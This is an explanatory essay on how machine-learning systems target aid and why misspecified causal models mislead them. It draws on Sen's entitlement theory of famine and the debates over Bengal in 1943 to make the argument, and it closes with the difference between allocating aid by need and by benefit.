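# Misspecified causal models in AI targeting of humanitarian and social aid

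## How aid is targeted and what machine learning adds

Targeting in humanitarian and social aid means choosing which places, households or people receive a benefit that does not go to everyone. Governments target cash grants, subsidised food and health insurance, while aid agencies target rations and emergency cash after a drought, flood or war. Governments and agencies have long relied on officials, village committees and survey formulas for these choices. Since about 2020, some have also used machine learning, in which software derives a rule from many examples instead of following one that a person wrote. The software uses data such as satellite images, mobile phone records, market prices and weather records to predict who is poor or where people will go hungry.

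To decide what to send, and to whom, an agency needs both such a prediction and a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what produced the hardship and how aid would change it. A causal model is misspecified when it omits or misstates something that determines which action works. Suppose a forecast correctly identifies a district where people will go hungry. The agency assumes the cause is a failed harvest and ships extra grain to the district's traders. If the shops are already full and labourers have lost the wages they used to buy food, the response will fail even though the forecast was right. The economist Amartya Sen documented famines of roughly this kind, in which the food supply had not fallen much.

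### Why agencies ration, and how they choose

The usual case for targeting is that a fixed sum lowers poverty more when it goes to poor people than when everyone gets a share. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank volume (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), makes this case but adds that programs achieve only part of this gain in practice, because finding the poor costs money and produces mistakes.

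Tax offices know most people's incomes in rich countries, but mostly not elsewhere. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) reports that 87.5 per cent of employed people in Indonesia and 79 per cent in Peru earned too little to owe income tax, so the state had no record of their incomes. Aid programmes in such countries need another way to choose recipients.

One way to target aid is geographic selection, in which a programme serves only certain districts or gives each district a quota of places. This works well for floods and earthquakes, which affect a limited area, but badly for ordinary poverty. Poor people live almost everywhere, so a programme confined to the poorest districts leaves out the poor in all the others.

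A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's living standard from easily observed traits such as its size, housing and assets. Hanna and Olken describe how governments build one. Enumerators go door to door, sometimes to millions of homes, and record the roof, the number of rooms, and whether the household has a television or refrigerator. A separate, smaller survey records the same traits along with what each household earns or spends. Governments use the smaller survey to fit a regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from several others, which gives each trait a weight. They then apply these weights to the door-to-door records to predict every household's income, and use the prediction to decide eligibility without observing the household's actual income.

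Community selection leaves the choice to neighbours or local leaders. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 programme in southern Bangladesh in which meetings of 12 to 25 residents picked out the poorest fifth of each neighbourhood. World Bank course slides list local knowledge and a local idea of need among the advantages of community selection, and list among its risks that a meeting may repeat exclusions the community already practises. The Bangladeshi meetings did apply their own idea of need, choosing widows and widowers more often than formulas did.

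Some programmes are designed so that mainly poorer people choose to take part. Public works schemes pay wages so low that anyone with a better job stays away, and food subsidies may cover broken rice and coarse flour, which richer families tend not to want. Universal programmes pay everyone, or everyone in a broad group such as children. Their main administrative task is to make sure nobody collects twice, but a fixed budget shared among more people means a smaller payment for each.

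Grosh and colleagues find that none of these methods is always better than the others, and many countries combine them. Senegal's family grant programme sets a quota for each locality, asks a local committee to list candidates, and then runs a proxy means test on the candidates.

### From a survey to a list of recipients

A proxy means test is already a prediction. Machine learning keeps the same logic and mostly changes the inputs, using data that exist for nearly everyone before an enumerator visits. One example is the Bangladeshi programme in Cox's Bazar district, where the charity GiveDirectly paid 30,000 taka (about $300) to 22,000 households, aiming to reach the poorest 21 per cent.

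The work began with a survey of a random sample of 5,006 households. The researchers used the answers to compute consumption per head, which became the label, the measured quantity that the model learns to predict. This label was the researchers' choice, and a model trained to predict an index of assets, or how often people skipped meals, would rank many households differently.

With the respondents' consent, phone companies supplied five months of records showing who called whom, when, for how long and near which tower, but not what anyone said. The researchers computed 1,578 statistics for each phone number from these records and matched them to the survey answers. They then trained an algorithm on three quarters of the matched households to find combinations of phone statistics that went with high or low consumption. They tested its predictions against the known consumption of the remaining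 quarter, which they had left out of the training, and repeated the process 100 times with different random splits.

A working programme then runs the trained model over the phone records of all applicants or all residents, most of whom have not been surveyed, and ranks them by predicted consumption. The budget sets the cut-off. In Cox's Bazar, there was enough money for 21 per cent of households, so the cut-off was set at that share. About 6 per cent of surveyed households had no usable phone data, and the researchers ranked them last for aid in their simulations, whatever their consumption.

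The patterns that such a model picks up need not be causal. GiveDirectly tells residents of Mzuzu, a city in Malawi, that people who make longer calls and international calls tend to spend more each day. Making these calls does not make people richer, but that does not matter for ranking households as long as the pattern holds among the people the programme scores.

More complex algorithms add less than one might expect. When Aiken and colleagues built a proxy means test from 45 household traits, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did slightly worse than a simple linear formula with a penalty on superfluous variables. Grosh and colleagues also found that complex methods had so far brought little benefit on ordinary survey data. Machine learning helps more with reach and speed. According to GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML* (2025), a phone-based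 system takes 6 to 18 months to set up, compared with 4 to 6 months for an in-person cash programme, but it can then select recipients within days of enrolment, or within seconds if fully automated.

### Two errors, and what the budget does to them

Any targeting method makes two kinds of mistake. Exclusion error is the share of people who meet the programme's standard for aid but do not receive it. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who do not meet that standard.

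A hypothetical programme has 300 places for 1,000 households, 300 of which are poor. Its formula selects 180 poor households and 120 others. Exclusion error, the share of poor households that get nothing, is 40 per cent (120 of 300). Inclusion error, the share of recipients that are not poor, is also 40 per cent (120 of 300). A lottery for the same places would reach 90 poor households on average, so both errors would average 70 per cent.

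The two figures agree only because there are as many places as poor households. If P is the number of poor households, N the number of places and S the number of poor households selected, then exclusion error is 1 − S/P and inclusion error is 1 − S/N. These are equal only when P equals N, unless the programme misses every poor household. The Bangladeshi programme made P equal N by design: it had places for 21 per cent of households and defined its target as the poorest 21 per cent.

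The example below keeps the formula the same and changes the budget. Its counts are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which a formula is most often right about the households it ranks as poorest.

| Places | Poor households selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 105 | 65% | 30% |
| 300 | 180 | 40% | 40% |
| 600 | 270 | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 (universal) | 300 | 0% | 70% |

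Cutting the number of places from 300 to 150 raises exclusion error and lowers inclusion error, even though the formula is no better or worse. Some error is unavoidable with any formula when the number of places differs from the number of poor households. If 300 households are poor, a programme with 150 places must exclude at least half of them, and one with 600 places must give at least half its places to households that are not poor.

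Measured targeting errors depend as much on the standard used as on the programme's budget. *Inclusion and Exclusion Errors in a 10-Person Economy*, a worked example from the World Bank volume, has four poor people and a programme meant for the poorest two. If the money goes to the third and fourth poorest instead, inclusion error measured against the poverty line is zero and exclusion error is 50 per cent, the same as if the programme had reached the right two. Measured against the programme's actual target, both errors are 100 per cent.

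Authors also define inclusion error differently. Hanna and Olken measure it as a share of all non-poor households, so the 120 wrongly included households above would give an error of 17 per cent (120 of 700) rather than 40. In their simulations for Indonesia and Peru, reaching 80 per cent of the intended households meant an inclusion error of 22 to 31 per cent. In the 1,000-household example, that would mean 154 to 217 non-poor recipients and 240 poor ones, so 39 to 47 per cent of recipients would be non-poor.

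The harm from including someone who isn't poor depends on whether money is short. Grosh and colleagues point out that when there are fewer places than poor people, each non-poor recipient takes a place that a poor person could have had. When the budget already covers all the poor, removing a non-poor recipient saves money but helps nobody who was left out. Inclusion and exclusion error rates also don't show how large a mistake is, because missing a household just under the poverty line counts the same as missing the poorest one in the village.

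Donors cut aid in 2025 and 2026, which pushed programmes towards the top row of the table. The International Rescue Committee reports in *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* that nearly 240 million people are living through humanitarian crises. It describes funding as "plummeting" and calls the choice of where and when to use what remains a strategic imperative. The World Food Programme (2026), the United Nations' food aid agency, plans to assist 91 million people in 2027 for just over $12 billion, or about $130 per person. In Somalia, the agency can reach only one in ten people in need, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). Even with perfect selection, the agency's own aid there would have an exclusion error of 90 per cent.

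Scarcity also makes cheap screening more attractive. Surveying a household costs about the same whatever the size of the programme, so when the budget shrinks but the number of people to screen does not, surveys take up a larger share of the money.

### Maps, lists and forecasts

"AI targeting" can mean mapping where poverty is, choosing households, or forecasting crises. These tasks need different labels and go wrong in different ways.

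A poverty map estimates living standards for small areas and can help agencies choose where to send aid. In Nigeria, high-resolution poverty maps guided emergency transfers to one million recipients, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*. These maps give one figure for everyone in a map square, so they cannot distinguish a poor family from a better-off neighbor. Satellite maps of damage have a similar limitation. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, a United Nations initiative called Disha compared satellite images from before and after to find damaged buildings, as described in Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). The resulting map does not distinguish someone who rented a room in a collapsed house from someone who owned every house on the street.

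Choosing households means ranking families or individuals, as in Cox's Bazar and, before that, in Togo during the pandemic. The most recent work is in Malawi, where a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu paid 12,800 low-income households during the lean season before harvest. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that the pilot cut delivery time from nine months to three and a half. In its Malawian programme, GiveDirectly enrolled 35 per cent of recipients through phone data and the other 65 per cent in person. So far the charity has tested only whether phone records match a household's spending at one moment. It scheduled results for 2026 from a study, with Malawi's government and two American universities, of whether the records can also identify people whose poverty deepens after a shock.

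Forecasts predict conditions in a place at a future date. The World Food Programme's HungerMap Live is a public platform that dates from January 2020 and covers more than 90 countries. It combines data on food insecurity, climate, conflict, prices and nutrition. In April 2026 the agency released a second version with new predictive features. Its staff in Somalia used the platform to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres north-west of Mogadishu, and then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who heads the agency's vulnerability analysis in the country, told UN News that "we knew it prior", before child malnutrition led to displacement or death. The account comes from the agency's own staff and does not show whether, or when, ordinary monitoring would have identified the same need.

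Renk also said that the new version helps to explain why conditions are getting worse, and the Somalia team uses it to help decide whether a community needs cash or specialised treatment for malnutrition. That choice depends on a judgment about causes. Somalia imports most of its food, so a district can go hungry after a failed harvest, a flood, a battle on the road to market or a price rise abroad, and cash helps only where there is food for sale.

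## Famine as a failure of entitlement

In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) bases his explanation of starvation on what each person can lawfully get hold of. He rejected the traditional explanation, which he called food availability decline, that famines happen because an area's total food supply has fallen. Sen argued that starvation happens to particular people, and that a shortage in the area is only one of several things that can leave them without food.

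### What a person can command

*The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani 1993) breaks the account into three parts. A person's endowment set is everything they legally own, including land, animals, tools, skills, the capacity to work, and memberships such as citizenship of a state that pays benefits. The entitlement mapping is the set of rates and rules by which the person can turn those resources into goods. It has a production part (how much grain a field yields), an exchange part (wages, prices, and whether anyone is hiring or selling) and a transfer part (the pensions, rations and benefits that the law grants). The entitlement set is every bundle of goods the person could lawfully obtain by applying the mapping to their endowment. It excludes stolen food, as well as charity, to which nobody has a legal claim.

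A person's endowment x yields an entitlement set E(x), and F is the set of all bundles that contain enough food to avoid starvation. The person suffers an entitlement failure when E(x) and F have no bundle in common. A famine is a large number of such failures in one community at the same time. Total food supply is not part of this condition and matters only through its effect on someone's endowment x or entitlement mapping E, for instance when a fall in supply raises the price of grain.

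Osmani lists four ways in which entitlement can fail, and a fisherman who lives mainly on rice can suffer all of them. Suppose he catches 4 kilograms of fish a day, sells it at 60 rupees a kilogram and buys rice at 40 rupees. His 240 rupees buy up to 6 kilograms of rice, and his family needs 3. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| What fails | What happens | Rice he can obtain per day |
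| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Catch and prices as above | 6 kg |
| Endowment | A storm wrecks his boat | 0 kg |
| Production | His catch falls to 1.5 kg | 2.25 kg |
| Exchange | Rice rises to 100 rupees | 2.4 kg |
| Transfer | He has no boat and lives on a state ration of 3 kg, which the state then stops | 0 kg |

When rice rises to 100 rupees, the fisherman can no longer feed his family, even though his boat is sound and his catch and the price of fish have not changed. Sen's formula for the most food a seller can obtain is q × p/r, where q is the quantity sold, p its price and r the price of food. If q is 4 and the family needs 3, they go short once p/r drops below 0.75. With fish at 60 rupees, that happens when rice passes 80 rupees. The family would have been safe if fish prices had risen in step with rice. The fisherman could eat his catch, but Sen points out that fish is a luxury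 in Bengal, and selling it for grain normally brings in far more calories than eating it. A proxy means test would give him the same score before and after the price rise, because his house, boat and family have not changed.

How people get their food therefore matters as much as how poor they are. A sharecropper, who farms someone else's land for a share of the harvest, may live no better than a hired labourer in an ordinary year. But the sharecropper receives rice, which can be eaten whatever its price, while the labourer receives money, which buys less when food prices jump. If the harvest failed on the sharecropper's plot while the labourer kept his job and rice stayed cheap, the labourer would be better off.

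### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main case was the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. Japanese forces had taken Burma in early 1942 and cut off its rice exports. That October a cyclone struck the coast, and floods and a fungus then damaged the winter crop. The official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated about 1.5 million deaths and named a serious rice shortage as the primary cause. Sen showed that the commission's own counting method gave about three million deaths, and he disputed its explanation of the cause.

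Sen estimated the food supply largely from the commission's data. The winter harvest of 1942, which provided most of the rice for 1943, was 17 per cent below the average of the preceding four years. But the total rice supply for 1943, including the smaller harvests and net imports, was only about 5 per cent below the average of the preceding five years, and 13 per cent above 1941, a year without famine. Sen then made corrections, choosing assumptions that went against his own case. With wheat included, supply was 11 per cent above 1941, or 9 per cent per head. Leaving out the extra imports that arrived in the last quarter of 1943, too late for many of the starving, lowered these figures to 9 and 7 per cent. Sen later wrote that supply had been at least 11 per cent above 1941, which is more than his corrected figures support.

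These figures imply that the rice supply in 1941 was about 16 per cent below the five-year average, which makes that year a weak benchmark for 1943. Even so, an explanation based on total supply must account for why 1941, which had less rice than 1943, passed without a famine. The commission's answer was that merchants and households had entered 1943 with less old rice in store, but neither it nor anyone else had data on stocks. Sen used two- and three-year averages as a substitute and found no run of bad years that would have emptied the stores.

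Prices moved very differently from supply. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of rice rose from 13 or 14 rupees per maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 21 rupees in March 1943, above 30 in May and 37 in August. Sen compared wage records from a farm and dairy near Bolpur, a town in western Bengal, with local rice prices.

| Month | Price of rice | Daily farm wage | Rice that a day's wage bought |
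| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

By May 1943 a day's work bought about a quarter of the rice it had bought in December 1941. In Bolpur, by that summer, a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as before. In a Calcutta market, whole fish bought 41 per cent as much rice in May 1943 as in December 1941. Fishermen also lost their boats, because the army removed larger vessels from the coast to keep them from a Japanese invasion force. They therefore suffered both the exchange failure and the endowment failure in the table above.

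The pattern of destitution fits these price movements. Sen used a survey of 386 villages by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues, who recorded what each family lived on before and after the famine. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6 per cent of fishing families became destitute, compared with 4.6 per cent of farm labourers' families and 1.3 per cent of peasants and sharecroppers. Another survey, of five villages in Faridpur district, found that 52 per cent of farm labourers' families and 18 per cent of cultivators' families were destitute. A fall in total supply could have raised prices and hurt the same occupations, so these figures do not settle what started the price rise. They do show that nobody could have identified the families who needed help from the total supply.

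Sen traced the price rise mainly to the war. The government paid for military construction largely by printing money, and soldiers, builders and factory workers spent their new earnings on food. Official schemes guaranteed cheap supplies to more than a million Calcutta employees and their dependants. Farm wages lagged behind. Once prices had doubled in a year, anyone who could borrow at 7 per cent had reason to buy rice and hold it. Sen believed that farmers and traders did so on a large scale after the winter harvest. Bans on exports from neighbouring provinces kept cheaper rice out.

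The government kept estimating the gap between the food Bengal needed and the food it had. In December 1942 that gap looked manageable, so officials did not expect a famine, although labourers near Bolpur had already lost much of their purchasing power. Sen judged that the government was roughly right about the quantity of food but "disastrously wrong in its theory of famines".

### Wollo and Bangladesh

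The Bengal famine reached people through the market, but many of the victims in Wollo, a province of north-eastern Ethiopia, in 1973 were farmers who ate what they grew. When the rains failed, they lost their crops and could starve even if food prices did not change. Nomadic herders, evicted tenants, and servants whom farmers could no longer keep also went hungry.

Ethiopia as a whole still had food. Sen took a government crop survey, counted every district with a harvest "substantially below normal" as having produced nothing, and still found a national loss of only about 7 per cent. Officials and aid workers had blamed the roads for food not reaching Wollo, but Sen replied that a main highway ran through the worst-hit area, that some grain was leaving the province, and that prices in Dessie, its chief grain market, had hardly risen. If buyers with money had faced a transport bottleneck,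 prices should have risen sharply. The 1973 prices of fifteen crops in Dessie ranged from 19 per cent below the average of the preceding three years to 10 per cent above it. However, Sen mentions reports of a brief earlier spike, which these yearly figures could hide.

According to Osmani, later researchers found that food supply fell more than Sen had thought. Whether there was a shortage also depends on which area one measures. Wollo itself clearly had too little food, and Sen could set that aside only by treating all of Ethiopia as one market where people with money could have bought food. This choice matters in practice because cash would have brought grain up the highway if Wollo's people lacked only money, but would have raised prices in Dessie if traders could not or would not come.

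In Bangladesh the supply figures support Sen's argument more clearly. In 1974, the famine year, 15.9 ounces of food grain were available per head each day, the most in any year from 1971 to 1975. Floods that summer hit during the busiest months for farm work, so labourers lost jobs at once, while the damaged crop was not due for harvest until after the famine. Expectations of a poor harvest helped push up the price of rice. By October a day's wage bought 45 per cent less rice than a year earlier.

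The three districts with the worst famine, Mymensingh, Rangpur and Sylhet, had grown 22, 17 and 10 per cent more rice than the year before. Between June and October, the amount of rice that a day's wage bought there fell by 70, 58 and 58 per cent. Across all 19 districts, the severity of famine was only weakly correlated with the fall in the rice value of wages (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Famine tended to be less severe where rice output had risen less (a correlation of −0.5 between famine and small rises in output), so using harvest figures to target aid would have sent it to the wrong districts.

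### How bad was Bengal's harvest?

Sen's estimate of Bengal's food supply depends on crop statistics that, according to the historian Mark Tauger and the economist Peter Bowbrick, failed to show a severe harvest failure. Tauger's main evidence is the brown spot fungus, which attacked the rice plants late in 1942. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, reports that officials did not recognise its effect until about April 1943. The plant pathologist S. Y. Padmanabhan later wrote that his field's literature recorded nothing as devastating. In the agriculture department's final forecasts, the winter crop was less than half its 1941 level in six divisions, mostly in the west of the province.

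Sen's corrections adjust for trade, population, timing and the general habits of the crop reporters, so none of them deals with an error of this kind. After correcting for late imports, he counted about 9.07 million tons of grain for 1943, some 750,000 tons more than in 1941. An overestimate of that size in the winter harvest would only bring 1943 level with 1941. For supply alone to have caused the famine, the error would have to be larger, or stores much emptier than in 1941.

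Bowbrick also doubts that the war boom could have taken enough food from the poor. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, he supposes that a tenth of the population grew richer and raised its consumption from 14 to 17 ounces of grain a day. Total demand would then rise by only 1.8 per cent. His figures for different classes even suggest that people who moved into industrial work would have eaten less rice. The calculation seriously weakens any account in which the newly rich simply ate the labourers' food. But in a province of about 60 million, 1.8 per cent of the grain would feed roughly a million people, and the loss did not fall evenly. Speculative buying could also have taken rice off the market without anyone eating more. Sen's explanation therefore depends heavily on hoarding.

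Bowbrick distinguishes shortages that a perfect redistribution of food could overcome from those so severe that some people must starve however the food is shared. He fears that someone who sees only a problem of distribution will not send for imports when they are the only remedy. Osmani answers that the cause of a famine does not dictate its cure, just as helping earthquake victims does not require undoing the earthquake. Extra food given to people who have lost their purchasing power helps them whether or not the total food supply has fallen. Sen had made the same point in his book, and he repeated in his replies to Bowbrick in 1986 and 1987 that imports are often necessary, or at least useful, in either kind of famine. He criticised the British government for refusing them.

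### The hoards that officials could not find

Bowbrick's fear nevertheless matches what happened in 1943. Officials in London, Delhi and Calcutta spent months insisting that Bengal had enough rice and that greedy or frightened people were hiding it. H. S. Suhrawardy, the provincial minister for food supplies, said in May that the doctrine of sufficiency "must be preached ad nauseam". Ó Gráda takes the title of his paper from that speech.

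The government then searched for the rice, sending local committees and 30,000 temporary workers through the countryside in June. In August, 2,850 officers inspected some 250,000 homes, shops and warehouses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah over two days. An internal memorandum in September reported that the searches had found stocks of a little over 300,000 tons in the districts, almost none of it surplus to local needs, and practically no hoards in Calcutta. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding or overcharging in July, only 43 concerned rice.

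Ó Gráda finds two more signs that rice was short. When a good harvest arrived at the end of 1943, anyone holding a large hoard should have rushed to sell. Prices fell, but by early 1944 rice still cost about as much in real terms as two years earlier, more than he would expect if large hoards had come onto the market. Bengalis also made 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, many of them forced sales by smallholders who needed money for food. He concludes that there was a real shortfall, though nobody can now measure it exactly. One leading merchant put it at a million tons. He thinks Bengal might have coped with such a shortfall in peacetime.

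The belief that grain was being hoarded helped keep food imports out of India. Leo Amery, the minister for India in London, had blamed hoarding for months, but by late July he was asking the war cabinet for grain. His colleagues replied that India's problem was hoarding and that imports would not solve it. They offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and a "token shipment" of at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Colombo for instructions. In September they decided they could not divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest. Ó Gráda blames the famine mainly on this unwillingness to take food and shipping from the war effort, and much less on speculators.

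Ó Gráda and Sen disagree about how much rice there was, but agree that the government should have brought in more. According to Sen, officials looked for a large shortage, did not find one and concluded that no famine was coming. Ó Gráda argues that the same officials faced a real shortage and dismissed it as bad distribution. A government that has learned from Sen to distrust supply figures could repeat the mistake Ó Gráda describes if it assumes that food must be somewhere and does not check.

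The geography of the deaths is also evidence against a simple shortage. The cyclone and the fungus mainly damaged the west of Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths from mid-1943 to mid-1944 occurred in the east. Ó Gráda compared 24 divisions of the province and found that the size of the fall in farm output did not help explain the rise in deaths. Eastern divisions normally bought rice from elsewhere, but it did not reach them during the famine. He regards this as support for an entitlement approach, though he rejects Sen's view of total supply.

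### An approach or a hypothesis

Osmani distinguishes Sen's hypotheses about particular famines from his entitlement approach, though readers often confuse the two. One such hypothesis is that wartime inflation starved the labourers of Bengal without any large fall in supply, and better evidence about the harvest could refute it. The entitlement approach is a way of searching for causes by asking what happened to each group's endowment and mapping. Under this approach, a harvest failure that ruins farmers or raises the price of rice is also an entitlement failure. On this reading, "entitlement failure causes famine" is true by definition, so crop statistics could not contradict it.

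Osmani traces part of the confusion to Sen's earlier paper on Bengal, *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (1977). Its definition covered failures of exchange but not a farmer's loss of his own crop, so readers naturally took exchange failure and food shortage as rival explanations. Sen's 1981 book added production to the definition, which could then cover the Chinese famine of 1959–61, in which a collapse of food production played a major part, and the African herders who lost their animals in the 1970s.

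Osmani says that the approach still rejects total food supply as the main quantity to watch, because famines can occur without a fall in the total, and even when it does fall, it cannot show why some groups starve while others eat normally. These points are useful, though perhaps modest. The economist T. N. Srinivasan called the approach "a fancy name for elementary ideas", but allowed that policymakers did not always understand those ideas. An aid agency also cannot work out what to send from a definition that fits every famine. It needs a specific hypothesis about which part of the mapping has failed, and that hypothesis can be wrong.

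Another critic, the famine and food policy researcher Stephen Devereux, argued in a 2001 review of the debate that Sen had treated famines too much as economic events. Governments and armies cause famines, disease causes much of the death, and household and community rules determine who eats. Sen had listed several of these limits himself. He wrote that the approach covers starvation rather than famine deaths, many of which come from epidemics. In Bengal, for example, hunger was worst in the third quarter of 1943, but the death rate peaked in December, as cholera, malaria and smallpox spread among weakened people.

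Sen conceded less on violence. Looting falls outside his theory because it takes food from people who have a legal right to it, and he agreed that the approach is "defective" where such seizures matter. But he thought that most recent famines had happened in societies with functioning law. In Bengal, people with no legal entitlement to food died in front of full food shops while the state guarded the owners' property. That answers the charge that he ignored power, at least for Bengal, but not for famines in which soldiers burn the crop.

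### War and siege

Alex de Waal, who studied famine in Sudan in the 1980s, saw families go hungry while they still owned animals or seed, because selling these would have ruined them the following year. One of his objections was that these families seemed to choose hunger, whereas Sen's definition of entitlement failure requires that they had no way to avoid it. Osmani replies that the definition only needs to cover more than one period, a possibility Sen had noted in a footnote. If a family can eat enough this year or next year but not in both, its entitlement over the two years has failed, whichever year it chooses. The reply seems right, and it matters for targeting. A household that still owns goats may be starving in order to keep them, and a formula that counts goats as wealth would rank it as less needy.

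De Waal also found that deaths in famines bore little relation to how far people's command over food had fallen. Flight, crowding, dirty water and disease explained more of the deaths. Osmani largely concedes this point, keeping the entitlement approach as an account of how famines start and accepting that it cannot describe how they develop. In a war, the start of a famine is hard to separate from its development, because the same attack drives people from their fields and into the camps where they fall ill.

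De Waal's later book, *Mass Starvation* (2017), blames most modern famines on political and military leaders, and the most recent ones fit that account. In August 2025, analysts using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale of acute hunger whose last phase is famine, confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Israel controlled what entered the Gaza Strip. In December, two months after a ceasefire, the analysts found that no part of the Strip was still in famine. In November, they had confirmed famine in two Sudanese towns, El Fasher and Kadugli. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, had besieged El Fasher for about a year and a half before capturing it in October.

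Sen's concept of entitlement covers part of this. The exchange part of the mapping includes limits on what people can buy, so a shopkeeper in a besieged town may have savings, a house and a trade, yet his entitlement set may contain no bundle with enough food. Osmani makes this point about the Chinese famine, where some townspeople had higher incomes than villagers but nothing to spend them on. Farmers who cannot reach their fields under shellfire have suffered a production failure. But if fighters take a family's grain, the family still owns it in law, and a theory of lawful command over food does not properly account for the loss. Redefining entitlement as whatever people can actually get would make the theory fit every siege, but it would lose the legal meaning that made Sen's description of the Bengal food shops so telling.

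For an aid agency, how the famine is labelled matters less than which part of the entitlement mapping has failed. Cash would have helped a labourer in Bolpur if traders could bring in more rice. In a sealed-off town, cash mostly changes who gets the remaining food, unless smugglers can get through. The amount of food that enters depends on the people holding the roads.

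## What makes the causal model behind a targeting system wrong

In Bengal in 1943, people agreed on how expensive rice was but disagreed about whether hoarding or scarcity was the cause, so more accurate price data would not have settled the question. A targeting system can likewise be wrong about causes even when its predictions are accurate.

### Omissions that change the decision

Economists and psychologists often draw a causal model as variables joined by arrows, as Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*. An arrow from harvest to hunger means that changing the harvest, with all else fixed, may change how many people go hungry. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another.

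In the simplest model of a drought, rain affects the harvest and the harvest affects hunger. *Assessing the Causal Impact of Humanitarian Aid on Food Security* (Cerdà-Bautista, Tárraga and colleagues, 2023) presents a fuller model for farming and herding households in Somalia, in which market prices, conflict and displacement also affect malnutrition. An agency that uses the simplest model cannot explain hunger in a district where the rains were good but the market failed.

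The short chain is misspecified for that district because it omits something that determines which action works. Statisticians use "misspecified" more broadly, for any model whose variables or equations poorly represent the process behind the data, and every model does this to some degree. Most such flaws don't harm an aid programme. Whether an omission matters depends on the decision. A model that ignores road closures may be good enough for choosing which farmers should get drought-resistant seed, but not for choosing between cash and food.

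A model can also include the right variables but reverse cause and effect. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) discusses disputes such as whether parents' behaviour shapes a child's personality or the child's personality shapes how the parents behave. The decision maker in its mathematical model has accurate data and the right form of equation, and is wrong only about the direction of causation. Collecting more of the same data would only make the decision maker more confident in the wrong answer.

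### Noise, bias and disputed goals

Random prediction error can look like a wrong causal model but needs a different repair. It makes a formula rate one family too rich and its equally poor neighbour too poor. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) studies how to divide cash when only household income is uncertain. Programmes usually treat predicted incomes as exact, so they spend too much on households that look very poor partly by chance. Yamin adjusted each estimate using its precision and the spread of incomes across all households. In simulations based on surveys from nine African countries, this adjustment reached about 1.8 times as many poor people within the same budget. It used the same predictions and the same assumption about what a transfer does.

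Biased data produce predictions that are consistently too high or too low for a particular group. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the example of health insurers and hospitals that choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. They use costs because billing records contain them, while health itself is not recorded as conveniently. A sick person who rarely gets to see a doctor has low medical costs and therefore ranks low. Replacing cost with a better measure of health would correct this without any new assumption about what the extra care achieves.

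People can also disagree about the goal without making a causal mistake. Two agencies may accept the same facts and the same estimates of what aid does, yet one wants to help the worst-off and the other wants the largest total improvement. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, ask organisations to debate this choice openly, because otherwise they make it by default when they adopt an existing tool.

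### Need without aid, and what aid changes

Statisticians separate need from benefit by defining two potential outcomes for each household. Let Y(0) be the rice a household would eat per day without aid and Y(1) the rice it would eat with aid. The benefit, or treatment effect, is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same household at the same time, so researchers have to estimate the missing one from other households.

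A model trained on families that received no aid estimates E[Y(0) | X], the average of Y(0) among families with observed traits X. Suppose it correctly predicts that two families will each eat 2 kilograms. Cash would raise one of them to 3 kilograms and leave the other at 2, because its local shop is empty. The model gives both families the same score and is right about both, but that score cannot show where cash would work. Raji and colleagues contrast the two rules that an agency could follow:

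- Allocate by need: choose families for whom E[Y(0) | X] is lowest.
- Allocate by benefit: choose families for whom E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] is highest.

A trait in a proxy means test can also predict a family's consumption without showing what would happen if an agency changed that trait. Families with iron roofs tend to eat better, so a roof helps to predict consumption. If an agency gave every family an iron roof, having one would no longer indicate the income usually needed to buy it, and the old pattern would not show how much anyone eats. Ambuehl and colleagues write the probability of Y among those observed with X as P(Y | X), and the probability of Y when someone sets X from outside as P(Y | do(X)).

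Not every decision needs the second quantity. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare one policymaker who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with another who wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. For the umbrella, a forecast is enough. If X₀ is the decision, Y the uncertain outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, the value of a little more X₀ is

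dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is how much the decision helps at a given level of Y, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on Y, which requires causal evidence. An umbrella is useful when it rains but does not affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the prediction matters. A rain dance can help only by bringing rain, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and only the causal effect matters.

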